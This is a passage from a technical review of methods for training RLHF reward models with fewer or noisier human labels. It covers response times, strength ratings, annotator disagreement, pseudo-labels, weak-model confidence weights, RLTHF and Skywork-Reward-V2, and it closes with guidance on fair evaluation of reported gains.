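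Li and colleagues tested whether the ratio helps find a person's favourite among many options within a fixed amount of that person's time. They fitted the diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times, then simulated that participant's answers. Their method picked the wrong favourite less often than methods that used only choices. But the simulated answers followed the diffusion model exactly, so the test doesn't show how well the ratio works if real people deviate from it.

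In the same simulations, an active selection rule that concentrated on close calls did worse than one that ignored closeness, partly because close calls used up more of the time budget. In the diffusion model with a = 1, a tie takes three times as long to judge as a pair with a strength of 3.

### Using time when each pair has one label

The ratio needs a mean choice and a mean time, but most comparisons in RLHF have a single label. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, train a model across many comparisons instead:

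1. Train an ordinary reward model on the choices, which gives a rough margin r̃ for every pair.
2. Predict the mean decision time t for the pair, either from r̃ or with a separate model.
3. Train the final reward model, with margin r, to minimise the average of (Y − (T − t)r̃ − rt)², where Y is the choice, coded as ±1, and T is the recorded time.

A simpler loss would be (Y − rt)², but any error in t then goes straight into the margin. If the predicted time is 10% too high, the estimated margin is 9% too low. The extra term compares the recorded time with the prediction and corrects most of this error. With unlimited data, the remaining error in the margin is

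(t − t₀)(r̃ − r₀)/t,

where t₀ and r₀ are the true values. If both first estimates are 10% too high, the final margin is off by only 0.9%.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error of choice-only learning grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows much more slowly. They also tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset for comparing AI-generated images. Their loss gave lower errors than the choice-only loss, but they simulated both the choices and the response times, using an existing reward model and the drift-diffusion formulas. The experiment therefore shows that the method works when the drift-diffusion model is right, but gives little evidence about how well it works with real annotators.

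### Reading, distraction and careless speed

The recorded response time also includes time spent before the decision, such as reading. For images, researchers often treat this extra time as constant, but Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks it may depend on the text. The two necklace answers from MultiPref contain 409 words, which take about 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If the decision itself takes three seconds for a strong preference and six for a weak one, a small variation in reading speed will hide that three-second difference.

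Li and colleagues found in simulations that using the full response time instead of the decision time made little difference. Those simulations added the same delay to every question for a given person, so the result doesn't carry over to responses that vary in length.

Inattention causes a different error. An annotator who answers the phone halfway through a comparison responds slowly, and so seems to have a weak preference. Someone who clicks without reading seems to have a strong one, so a method that gives fast labels more influence would give these careless labels the most influence. Li and colleagues warn that attention varies in crowdsourced work and suggest filtering answers with eye-tracking, but that requires extra equipment and would be intrusive for people labelling at home.

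### Ranking comparisons within one annotator

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses answer times without modelling how they depend on preference strength. It assumes only that, within a group of similar comparisons, faster answers tend to mean stronger preferences. A group might contain one annotator's labels on responses of similar length. The method sorts the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger margins to the faster ones.

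The training objective treats the order as a series of picks. With two comparisons whose margins are s₁ for the faster answer and s₂ for the slower one, the probability of the recorded order is

e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂)/(e^(s₂) + 1).

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a margin of zero. This comparison is always ranked last, which pushes the other two margins above zero. Margins of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.49, and swapping them reduces it to 0.22. With only one comparison in the group, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, so labels without a recorded time can stay in the dataset as groups of one.

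The researchers first tested the method on artificial datasets of 50 training comparisons, divided among five groups with different response speeds. The table shows accuracy at predicting new choices, averaged over 100 runs. The simulated response times followed the diffusion model in one set of tests and a simpler formula with random variation in the other.

| Method | Diffusion model | Simpler formula |
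|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| ResponseRank within groups | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| ResponseRank with all groups pooled | 69.9% | 71.0% |
| ResponseRank with shuffled times | 67.2% | 67.3% |

Useful response times raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.9 points, while shuffled ones lowered it by more than 9 points. Pooling the groups also gave lower accuracy than ignoring response times, although the paper's main text describes it as slightly better. A developer who can't separate fast annotators from slow ones is therefore better off leaving response times out.

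Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref using real annotators' response times, and the models did poorly on RewardBench 2, even though the researchers grouped labels by annotator and used response length to form the rankings. They suspect the recorded times covered more than the choice itself, because the labelling task also asked annotators to rate the strength of their preference, judge several criteria separately and give reasons. Simpler labelling tasks might give better results, but this is the only test described here that trained a language reward model on recorded human times.

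Agreement among the four annotators worked better as a measure of strength. Using it raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer comparisons. A model trained with random strengths didn't score higher on RewardBench 2, so the gain there depended on the agreement data. However, every comparison needed four labels, and the experiment didn't test whether labeling four times as many pairs once each would have helped more.

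### Strength ratings as a margin

Many labelling tasks ask directly how much better the preferred response is. The simplest way to use the answer is to subtract a required margin k in the reward model's loss:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − k).

Suppose the reward model already scores the preferred response higher by 2. The label then pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.12 if k = 0, 0.27 if k = 1, and 0.73 if k = 3. Labels with strong ratings therefore keep widening the gap after ordinary training would have almost stopped.

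Meta used this loss for its Llama 2 models in 2023. Annotators chose between four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta tested margins from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, and they improved the helpfulness reward model mainly on pairs with a clear winner. Meta dropped the margins for Llama 3 in 2024 because the benefit shrank as the dataset grew.

The margin also makes a flipped label more harmful when its rating is strong. If the reward model correctly favours the other response by 2, the flipped label pushes the wrong way with force 0.99 at k = 3, compared with 0.88 without a margin. The developer also has to choose the values of k, since the word "significantly" doesn't determine whether k should be 1 or 3.

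Annotators also use the scale differently from one another. Kaufmann and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing ratings only within one annotator and using only their order. On MultiPref, this raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. They point out that the ratings are noisy and have only two levels, one much more common than the other, which leaves few comparisons to rank against each other.

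The ratings do seem to contain some information. In the small repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people were more consistent on comparisons they hadn't first rated "slightly better", choosing the same side again in 34 of 46. Stated confidence may be less useful. MultiPref's annotators often disagreed with each other, yet they called themselves absolutely or fairly confident in 96% of their labels, so their stated confidence can't do much to separate good labels from bad.

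Strength ratings take no extra human effort if they are already in the dataset or the labelling task has to collect them anyway. Adding a strength question to a choice-only task gives the annotator another judgment to make on every comparison. It can also make response times harder to use, as MultiPref may illustrate.

### When disagreement isn't error

Dawid–Skene and Crowd-BT assume each comparison has one true answer. Huang and colleagues say their estimated preference isn't meant to be a single objectively correct answer, but their method still scores annotators by how well they match it. This can leave people who hold a minority view with little or no influence.

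Suppose half the comparisons in a dataset are about facts and half are about whether to be brief. Every annotator is right on 95% of the factual comparisons. Most annotators prefer the short answer in 95% of the style comparisons, while a minority prefers the long answer just as consistently. Measured against the majority, a minority annotator is right 95% of the time on facts and 5% of the time on style, or 50% overall. A method that estimates a single accuracy for each person therefore gives that annotator's votes zero weight. This discards the minority's style preferences and also its judgments on facts, which are as accurate as anyone's.

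Labellers often disagree for reasons other than error. When Yeh and colleagues examined why votes split on HH-RLHF, they found almost no plain mislabelling. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues also conclude that most disagreements don't fit the assumption that they are noise. They found that ordinary reward models fail to distinguish a unanimous preference from a contested one.

Giving split comparisons less weight also changes which topics the model learns most about. In the examples from Huang and colleagues, consistency weights tend to be high for questions with objective answers and low for creative writing and personal advice. A developer who wants a good writing assistant may therefore be giving less weight to the labels that matter most.

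Filtering out disagreement is more justified when an annotator has no real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues base this argument on survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Other studies show that answers change with a question's wording, such as whether it describes a treatment by its survival rate or its death rate. The researchers argue that some preference labels are unreliable in the same way, especially on values and unfamiliar questions, and they propose treating labels according to their source.

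| Source of the label | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| The annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires it | Exclude the label or give it less weight |
| The annotator forms a preference on the spot, and it changes with context | Improve the question and use the label cautiously |
| The labelling task distorts the answer | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| The annotator has a stable preference | Train on it, and represent real differences between people |

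The evidence comes from two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on nearly a fifth of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If these annotators had only added random noise, the averages should have stayed about the same. The choice of whom to exclude therefore matters, but the shift doesn't prove that the remaining annotators are closer to what people want.

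### Checking validity, then modelling groups

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether each annotator's labels are consistent with one another before comparing them with other people's. Someone who consistently prefers long answers passes the first check, unlike someone who guesses. The minority annotators in the invented dataset above would therefore keep their full weight.

Some checks use data the developer may already have. If the software shows the two responses in random order, an annotator should choose the left one about half the time. Annotators in MultiPref gave an average of 184 labels each. With that many labels, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so a rate of 70% would be a clear warning. Testing whether people give the same answer on another day requires repeated questions, which add human work unless the dataset already contains them.

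Repeat tests also need to account for difficulty. At a true margin of 0.2, an honest annotator whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model will repeat an earlier choice only 50.5% of the time, compared with 79% at a margin of 2. An annotator given many close comparisons would therefore look unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference that is worth learning.

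Consistency checks can't detect when annotators read the instructions differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may still label consistently. Personalising the model to each of them would be a mistake if the developer just needed to write clearer instructions.

If the differences are real, a developer can train a separate reward function for each group. The probability that an annotator prefers the first response is then

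π₁σ(m₁) + π₂σ(m₂) + … ,

where π₁ is the probability that the annotator belongs to group 1 and m₁ is that group's margin. Training works much like Dawid–Skene. It estimates which group each annotator belongs to, fits the rewards, and repeats. In the invented dataset, one style label makes the matching group 19 times as likely as the other, and a second label for the same style raises this to 361. Both groups can share what the model learns about facts, so the minority's labels on facts still count.

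*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) predicts how each annotator would label an example. The developer then explicitly chooses whose predicted votes should count, a choice that is left implicit when labels are set by majority vote.

Fitting a separate reward for each group makes the estimates less precise. If a group supplies 30% of the labels and its reward is fitted only to those, the standard errors of its estimated margins are about 1.8 times as large as if all the labels came from that group. The developer must also decide what the policy should do when groups want different things. The policy could ask users what they prefer, but if it just maximises the average reward, a large group can still outweigh a small one.

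Validity checks should come before the grouping. Otherwise, annotators who always click the left response could form a cluster that looks like a group with its own values. Both steps require a record of which labels came from the same person, and many public preference datasets don't include one.

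## Extending labels to comparisons nobody judged

Annotators never judge most pairs of responses, but a developer can still add some of these pairs to the training data. Their labels might follow logically from other labels, carry over from a nearly identical pair, or come from a model's predictions. Unjudged data can also give the reward model a better starting point without adding labels. In each case, the gain depends on an assumption or a model that may be wrong.

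### Inferring pairs from an ordering

If people prefer A to B and B to C, they probably prefer A to C, so a developer can record that label without asking. Sorting makes systematic use of this. Merge sort first compares responses two at a time, then repeatedly merges two sorted lists by comparing the best response left in each. Sixteen responses take four rounds:

1. Eight comparisons turn the 16 responses into eight sorted pairs.
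2. At most 12 comparisons merge the pairs into four lists of four.
3. At most 14 comparisons merge those into two lists of eight.
4. At most 15 comparisons merge the last two lists.

The total is at most 49 comparisons. The finished ordering covers all 120 pairs, so it supplies at least 71 labels that nobody gave.

One early mistake can make many of these labels wrong. Suppose the first comparison is between the best and worst of 16 responses, and the annotator clicks on the worst by mistake. Merge sort then puts the best response behind the worst in their list and can't compare it with any other response until the worst has been placed. The worst response loses every later comparison, so it goes to the bottom in each merge, and the best response goes below it. The best response therefore finishes last, which makes 15 of the 120 labels wrong.

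In general, if a first-round flip involves two responses k places apart in the true order, and every later label is right, k pairs end up wrong. When responses are matched at random, an average of 5.7 pairs end up wrong. If people had judged all 120 pairs separately, the flip would have affected only one label, and the best response would still have won its other 14 comparisons.

Sorting also requires many comparisons between responses of similar quality, because it has to compare any two responses that end up next to each other in the ranking. Their order can't be inferred from other comparisons. Mistakes are more likely on these pairs, but they usually do less damage.

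The 120 labels come from 49 choices between two options, so they carry at most 49 bits of information, whereas independent labels on every pair could carry up to 120. A training loss that adds up all 120 pairs counts some judgments several times, and standard errors that treat the labels as independent will be too small by a factor of about 1.6 or more. Giving each pair a weight of 49/120 corrects the total, but one wrong judgment can still make several inferred labels wrong.

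Inferred labels add little to a Bradley–Terry reward model, because training that raises A's score above B's and B's above C's already puts A above C. Sorting mainly helps by letting people skip comparisons whose answers are predictable.

That benefit depends on consistent preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* notes that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, typically when responses are nearly tied, the task is subjective, or groups of annotators disagree. Merge sort can't reveal such a cycle because it skips the comparison between A and C once the other two labels imply their order. All 49 judgments also concern one prompt, and a reward model that must handle many topics may learn more from 49 comparisons on different prompts.

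### Altered copies

Some changes to a comparison shouldn't affect which response people prefer. In data augmentation, a developer makes these changes automatically and gives each altered copy the original label.

SURF, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2022, reuses labels on cropped clips of simulated robots. An annotator compares two short clips of a robot's behaviour, and SURF crops both at random and keeps the annotator's label. If each clip has 60 steps and a crop keeps 50 consecutive ones, there are 11 ways to crop each clip, so one comparison yields 121 labelled pairs. The label usually still fits, since a robot that walks better over 60 steps probably also walks better over 50, but it may not if the robot fell over in the last five steps and the crop removes the fall.

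*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia et al., 2023) compared SURF with PEBBLE, the method it extends. Each method's score was the reward its policy earned during training, divided by the reward earned by a policy trained on the simulator's true reward. With 50 labels, SURF scored higher than PEBBLE on all three movement tasks in the main results. With 500 labels, it scored higher on two but lower on the third, with 0.56 against PEBBLE's 0.86. SURF also adds labels predicted by a model, so these results don't isolate the effect of cropping.

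Text can be changed safely in fewer ways. Translating a prompt into another language and back, as Qu and colleagues did to test a policy's consistency, usually preserves its meaning. Translating the responses this way is riskier. It can spoil a joke or change "may" to "will" in medical advice, and people may have preferred one response because of such details.

Swapping the order of two responses is safe if the label moves with them, but it only helps models that read both responses together. A Bradley–Terry reward model scores each response separately, so a swap only changes the sign of the margin. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small labelling model on pairs in both orders and compared it with one that scores each response separately. Policies had an average win rate of 66.9% when trained on labels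 from the pairwise model and 69.8% when trained on labels from the separate scorer. One suspected cause is that the pairwise model could still give inconsistent answers when the order changed.

Testing a reward model on altered copies can also show whether it needs this kind of training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* removed personal details from comparisons or replaced them with neutral placeholders. Its reward models still preferred the labelled response more than 99% of the time, so training on such copies would have added very little.

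None of these copies contains a new judgment. If the original label is wrong, all 121 copies repeat the mistake, which can do much more damage than a single wrong label.

### Learning from unlabelled data first

A reward model for a robot has to learn how the robot moves as well as which movements people prefer. Only the preferences require labels. REED, the method that Metcalf and colleagues propose, learns about movement from the robot's own experience:

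1. The robot acts, and the software stores every state, the action that the robot took and the state that followed.
2. A network turns each state and action into a list of features, and learns to predict the features of the next state from them.
3. A linear layer turns the features into a reward, and training fits that reward to the preference labels.
4. The policy trains on the reward and produces new experience, and the cycle repeats.

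Researchers call this semi-supervised learning because it combines a few labels with a large amount of unlabelled data. When a reward is a weighted sum of d features, the error from fitting it to n labels is roughly proportional to √(d/n). Using a tenth as many features therefore reduces the error about as much as collecting ten times as many labels, provided the remaining features still capture what people care about.

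REED has two versions. The contrastive version learns to pick the true next state from several candidates, while the distillation version learns to match that state's features directly. The table shows their scores on three simulated movement tasks.

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | SURF, 50 labels | REED distillation, 50 labels | REED contrastive, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
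| Two-legged walker | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Four-legged walker | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Running cheetah | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Metcalf and colleagues claim that REED achieves with 50 labels what existing methods achieve with 500. The table supports this only loosely. Even the better version of REED falls short of the 500-label baseline on two of the three tasks, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which version to choose. They also report in their abstract that REED recovers 83% of the true-reward policy's performance on the four-legged walker. In their main results, 83% is the score of a competing method called MRN, and REED's best score is 65%.

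Still, REED's better version roughly doubles or triples PEBBLE's score at 50 labels on the two-legged walker and the cheetah. An extra training task based on altered images didn't have this effect. With 50 labels, the two-legged walker scored 5.6% with that task and 5.5% without it. Learning to predict movement therefore seems to matter more than just having a second training task.

The gains were smaller when a robot arm had to press a button or push an object into a hole. These tasks required thousands of labels, and the distillation version often collapsed, giving every state the same features. That makes the next state's features trivial to predict but useless to the reward model.

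Simulated annotators provided all the labels, and most of them compared the clips by the programmed reward. REED trained its added network only on how the robot moved, without using preferences.

Reward models for text benefit similarly from pretraining. Afzali and colleagues built their labelling model from a language model with only 125 million parameters. They replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single score, then trained the whole model on human labels. The model had already learned about language in pretraining, so it mainly had to learn from the labels what people prefer.

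### Letting a model label more pairs

A model trained on human labels can also judge pairs that no person has seen. Its answers are called pseudo-labels, and the usual procedure is a loop:

1. Train a reward model on the human labels.
2. Use it to predict the preferred response in each unjudged pair.
3. Keep the predictions whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 90%.
4. Retrain on the human labels and the accepted pseudo-labels.
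5. Repeat with the new model.

Pseudo-labels contain no new information about what people want, because they depend only on the human labels, the text of the pairs and the labelling model's earlier training. They can still help, because the model averages over many human labels and may smooth out random mistakes. They can also pass on what the model learned in pretraining.

A stricter threshold keeps fewer labels, but more of them are correct. Suppose a model labels 10,000 nearly tied pairs and gets 30% wrong. If the errors were random, these labels would be as useful as (1 − 2 × 0.3)² × 10,000 = 1,600 correct ones. A threshold that keeps 3,000 pairs with 5% wrong would raise this to 2,430, but a stricter one that keeps 500 with 1% wrong would lower it to 480.

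In practice, pseudo-label errors are systematic, and retraining can reinforce them. Suppose annotators happened to favour longer answers in the first few labels, and the reward model adds 1 to the margin for every extra 100 words. If one response is 300 words longer than the other, the model predicts a 95% chance of it being preferred, so the pair passes a 90% threshold. If it is only 100 words longer, the predicted chance is 73%, and the pair doesn't pass.

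The loop then trains on the accepted pairs as though the longer answer were certainly better. Each of these labels increases the reward for length, so the model becomes more confident without any new evidence from people. Once that reward reaches 2.2 per 100 words, the pairs with a 100-word difference also pass the threshold.

Training on the predicted probability instead of a definite label avoids the first step of this process. If the model predicts 95% and the training target is also 95%, the update is zero. But this means a model can't improve just by copying its own predictions, so useful pseudo-labels require a change in the training data, another model or new human labels.

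### Confidence weights from small language models

Afzali and colleagues replace the threshold with a weight. Their small labelling model, or weak model, learns from part of a human-labelled dataset and then labels the rest. If it gives two responses a margin of Δ, the comparison gets the weight

C = 2σ(|Δ|) − 1.

The weight is 0 for a tie, 0.46 at a margin of 1 and 0.91 at a margin of 3. In one comparison, the prompt asks for good Pixar films and both responses recommend several. Its weight is 0.02, so it has almost no effect on the policy.

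At the start of DPO training, when the policy has no preference yet, this weight produces the same gradient as using the weak model's probability as the target. Later, a probability target stops widening the policy's gap once it matches the weak model's margin, while a weighted label keeps widening it, though more slowly than an ordinary label would.

The main experiments trained the weak model on 30% of the human labels, or about 21,000 of the 70,781 comparisons left after length filtering for HH-RLHF. A larger model then trained only on the weak model's labels for the other 70% of comparisons. The table compares this larger model with ordinary DPO on all the human labels. For the win rates, a reward model judged each model's responses against those of a supervised starting model.

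| Policy | Dataset | All human labels | 30% human labels, then weighted weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 69.2% | 72.9% |
| OPT-1.3B | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| OPT-1.3B | HH-RLHF, both parts | 71.9% | 69.9% |
| OPT-1.3B | TL;DR | 54.2% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 58.5% | 70.8% |
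| Qwen2.5-7B | HH-RLHF, both parts | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TL;DR | 63.4% | 64.4% |

The weighted weak labels did better in seven of eight settings. With 20% of the human labels, they scored 70.3%, against 69.7% for the full set, but each figure comes from a single run and the difference is too small to show which is better. The number of human labels used is also unclear. The size of the filtered dataset implies about 14,000, but Afzali and colleagues elsewhere equate 20% of HH-RLHF with 34,000.

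These results are surprising because the weak models matched only about 64% of the human labels on the combined HH-RLHF data. Much of the gain seems to come from weighting the labels by confidence. Without weights, the weak model's labels beat human labels on the same pairs by an average of only 1.0 points for OPT-1.3B and 0.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B on HH-RLHF. The runs with human labels had no confidence weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether weighted human labels would do better.

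Another doubt is that the human and weak-label runs may have had different baselines, because each run's supervised starting model learned to imitate the responses marked as preferred in that run's own labels. In a more convincing, direct comparison of the Qwen2.5-7B policies, the judges scored the weak-label policy's response higher on more than half the prompts in all four datasets.

Weighting did better than a threshold in all six settings where both were tested, with an average win rate of 72.3% versus 68.5% for keeping the most confident 30%. More than half of the total difference came from one setting, Qwen2.5-7B on helpfulness. Weighting also has the practical advantage of not requiring a choice of threshold, since the best one varied between datasets.

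Confidence weights can't correct a bias in the original labels. When the weak model learned from 80% helpfulness and 20% harmlessness comparisons instead of equal shares, the policy's harmlessness win rate fell by 4.4 points. Another test included planted comparisons that marked harmful responses as better. Increasing their share from 5% to 20% reduced the harmlessness win rate from 69.3% to 65.1%.

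The weak model also became unreliable when the policy generated new responses. Online DPO on HH-RLHF reached a win rate of 55.1% using the weak model with confidence weights, compared with 85.3% using a ready-made reward model of about the same size. The weak model had learned only from an older set of responses, which differed from the policy's new ones.

### Correcting a language model's labels with RLTHF

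Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start with a general language model instead of human labels. GPT-4o labels every pair, and people correct some of its mistakes. One round works like this:

1. Train a reward model on the current labels.
2. Rank all pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with their labels.
3. Reverse the labels that it contradicts most strongly, and send people the next part of the ranking.
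4. Build a new training set from the human labels, each repeated four times, and the pairs on which the reward model most clearly agrees with GPT-4o.

The researchers ran this on a quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset. This required human labels for about 9,700 of HH-RLHF's 161,000 pairs (6%) and about 6,500 of TL;DR's 93,000 (7%). The table shows the resulting policies' win rates against a supervised model, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

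| Training labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with the same number of human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF reportedly does better than full human labelling with 6–7% of the effort, but the "human" labels in these experiments had been changed to match a reward model. Xu and colleagues trained this model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR.

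The experiment therefore shows that a small number of answers from one reward model can train another to imitate it. Those answers depended on all the original human labels, so the 6–7% figure understates the human work behind them. Xu and colleagues made the change because real labelling mistakes tend to fall among the pairs that RLTHF sends to people, and the loop would spread those mistakes. A developer using real annotators would face the same problem.

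The ablations show that retraining achieves little without new labels. With starting labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of retraining without human corrections raised the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.7%, while the full method reached 87.7%. With corrections but without repeating the human labels or leaving out doubtful pairs, accuracy reached only 75.8%, because GPT-4o mini's remaining mistakes outweighed the corrections.

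### Human-guided labels in Skywork-Reward-V2

The Skywork project began with about 40 million comparisons from public datasets, nearly all of which already had labels of uncertain quality. In the first stage, people verified a set of comparisons, and the team used this set to test a reward model. For each comparison the reward model got wrong, the software retrieved up to eight similar ones from the unverified pool. Several language models labelled these, using similar human-verified comparisons as examples. Eight rounds of this process produced about a million comparisons.

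No people took part in the second stage. The existing label was kept if the reward model gave the response marked as better more than a 50% chance of winning. Otherwise, the label came from the language models. Because this cut-off didn't require high confidence, a biased label could be kept just because the reward model had the same bias. For part of the pool, the team added a stricter check with a second reward model, trained only on human-verified comparisons.

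The two stages produced 26 million curated comparisons. Adding 12 million uncurated ones to an earlier version of the dataset had brought almost no improvement, so the curation mattered. An ablation of the first round suggests the human contribution mattered most. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, whereas human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-verified examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with having them label without examples.

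The team got these gains partly by asking more of each annotator. Annotators' work raised the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the prompt and the responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had search engines, help from language models and notes on what a good response needed. Annotators had to check facts and have a language model run code before making a final judgment.

Fewer than 20 annotators took part over about nine months. At the reported 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, they would have produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 annotations, costing $8,000 to $84,000 in total at $0.10 to $0.70 each. These annotations guided the curation of 26 million comparisons, but the count excludes earlier human judgments already in the public datasets.

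### Whether human work fell or moved

| Method | Human labels used | What the added model already knew | Change in human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 16 responses | At most 49 per prompt | No added model | Reduced from 120 comparisons |
| SURF and REED | None; simulated labels only | Nothing about preferences | Reduced only in simulation |
| Confidence-weighted weak labels | About 21,000 for HH-RLHF at 30% | General language, from pretraining | Reduced by 70–80% |
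| RLTHF | About 9,700 and 6,500, after a reward model had altered the labels | Enough to match 75–79% of the labels unaided | Fewer labels, but on harder pairs |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Roughly 80,000 to 120,000 | General knowledge, plus labels from public datasets | Moved to careful verification |

The fairest test of an implicit method keeps the human labels the same and checks whether the added labels help. Afzali and colleagues did this by training one policy directly on the human-labelled part of HH-RLHF and another on the weak model's labels for the rest. The second policy did better at every split they tried. It trained on more comparisons whenever the human-labelled part was smaller, but nobody had to judge the extra ones.

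Xu and colleagues also held the number of human labels constant when they compared RLTHF with random selection. They used RLTHF both to choose which pairs people labelled and to decide which of GPT-4o's labels to trust, so the test combines the two effects. A developer who already has a fixed set of human labels can use RLTHF only for the second purpose. Driss and colleagues did something similar when they learned weights for a mixture of human and Gemini labels.

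The Skywork pipeline is harder to call implicit because its annotators did more work per comparison. Its language models also needed human guidance to come close to the human labels. On objective questions, they matched 93% of the labels when the prompt included similar verified examples, compared with 75% without guidance. People working without language models matched 81%. However, the annotators who created the reference labels had used language models, which probably made other language models more likely to agree with them.

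## Testing whether a reported gain is real

Evidence for an implicit method usually comes from comparing a model trained with the method to one trained without it. But the two models often differ in other ways. One may have trained for longer, on less data or with better settings, and any of these differences can shift a win rate by several points.

### Conditions for a fair test

A developer who wants to isolate the effect of a method needs a test that meets five conditions:

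1. All models use the same human labels, or the same labelling budget if the method chooses what people label. Otherwise the gain may come from extra human judgments, including those in a target set.
2. If the method discards data, another model trains on a random subset of the same size. Otherwise the gain may come from training on less data.
3. All models train for the same number of steps, and the developer tunes each one equally carefully. Otherwise the method may only have moved the policy further from its starting point, which ordinary training could also do.
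4. The developer repeats every run with several random seeds. Otherwise a lucky run can pass for an improvement.
5. The method doesn't touch the test labels. Removing doubtful comparisons from a test set makes almost any model look more accurate.

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) included a random subset and repeated seeds in their tests of GAPO, a method that gives less weight to fragile comparisons. GAPO shifts the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average margin in a batch, measured by the policy's own probabilities. It gives the least weight to the comparisons whose margins fall the most.

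One test used this measure of fragility to select training data. A model trained on the most stable 30% of comparisons in a dataset scored 13.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 12.8 for a random 30% and 9.8 for the least stable 30%. Choosing stable comparisons therefore added one point over random selection, so the four-point gap between the most and least stable subsets overstates the gain.

A single run can misstate a gain by a lot. In the main experiment on Mistral-7B, GAPO had a length-controlled win rate of 35.7%, against 32.1% for SimPO. With three new seeds, GAPO scored between 33.9% and 35.3%, and SimPO between 30.4% and 33.0%. The average gain was 3.1 points, but comparing one run of each method could have given a gain anywhere from 0.9 to 4.9 points. GAPO's original 35.7% is also higher than all three of its repeats. This often happens when researchers develop a method on one seed,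 because they keep the choices that happen to suit it.

It is harder to check whether the new method and the baseline were tuned equally. For ordinary DPO on Llama-3-8B, Cho, Kim and Kim list scores of 18.2%, 15.5% and 15.9% on three measures. The paper that introduced Selective DPO lists the same scores. Separate training runs are unlikely to match to a tenth of a point on all three, so at least one of the papers probably took its baseline scores from earlier work. If so, only the new method had its settings chosen for the comparison.

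### How many prompts and runs a test needs

If a policy wins about half its comparisons on 2,000 independent prompts, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/2,000), or 1.1 percentage points. The standard error rises to 1.8 points on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, and to 5 points on 100 prompts.

These figures leave out the variation between training runs. For RW-DPO at a flip rate of 30%, the standard deviation across seeds was 2.9 points. If the two sources of error are independent, the total uncertainty for one run on 2,000 prompts is about 3.1 points. Using four times as many prompts would reduce it only to 3.0, while averaging the results of three training runs would reduce it to 2.0.

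### When the test labels are wrong

Reward-model accuracy has a further problem, because the labels in the test set can be wrong too. If each test label is wrong with probability e, regardless of what the model predicts, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If e = 25% of the test labels are wrong, models with true accuracies of 80% and 90% score about 65% and 70%, which halves the measured gain from 10 points to 5. A perfect model would score about 75%. If the two models are tested on separate sets of comparisons, detecting the smaller difference with the same confidence takes about seven times as many comparisons.

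Errors that training and test labels share can even reverse the result. Suppose the same annotators labelled both sets and wrongly chose the longer response in 25% of comparisons. A reward model that reproduces all their choices, including the errors, scores 100%. One that is always right scores only 75%, so a method that removed the bias would appear to make the model worse.

Accuracy may also barely fall when label errors do real damage. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly flipping some of the training labels. Flipping 10% lowered the accuracy of DeBERTa, a small model, by only 0.9 points, so a method that corrected every flip could have gained less than a point. The average margin was far more sensitive, halving at a flip rate of about 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. This fits the earlier calculations, in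 which random flips shrank margins but did not change the ranking.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also found that flipping 30% of labels had little effect on accuracy. On UltraFeedback, the flips made an overconfident reward model less confident, which reduced its calibration error (the gap between its predicted probabilities and its actual success rate) from 0.183 to 0.086.

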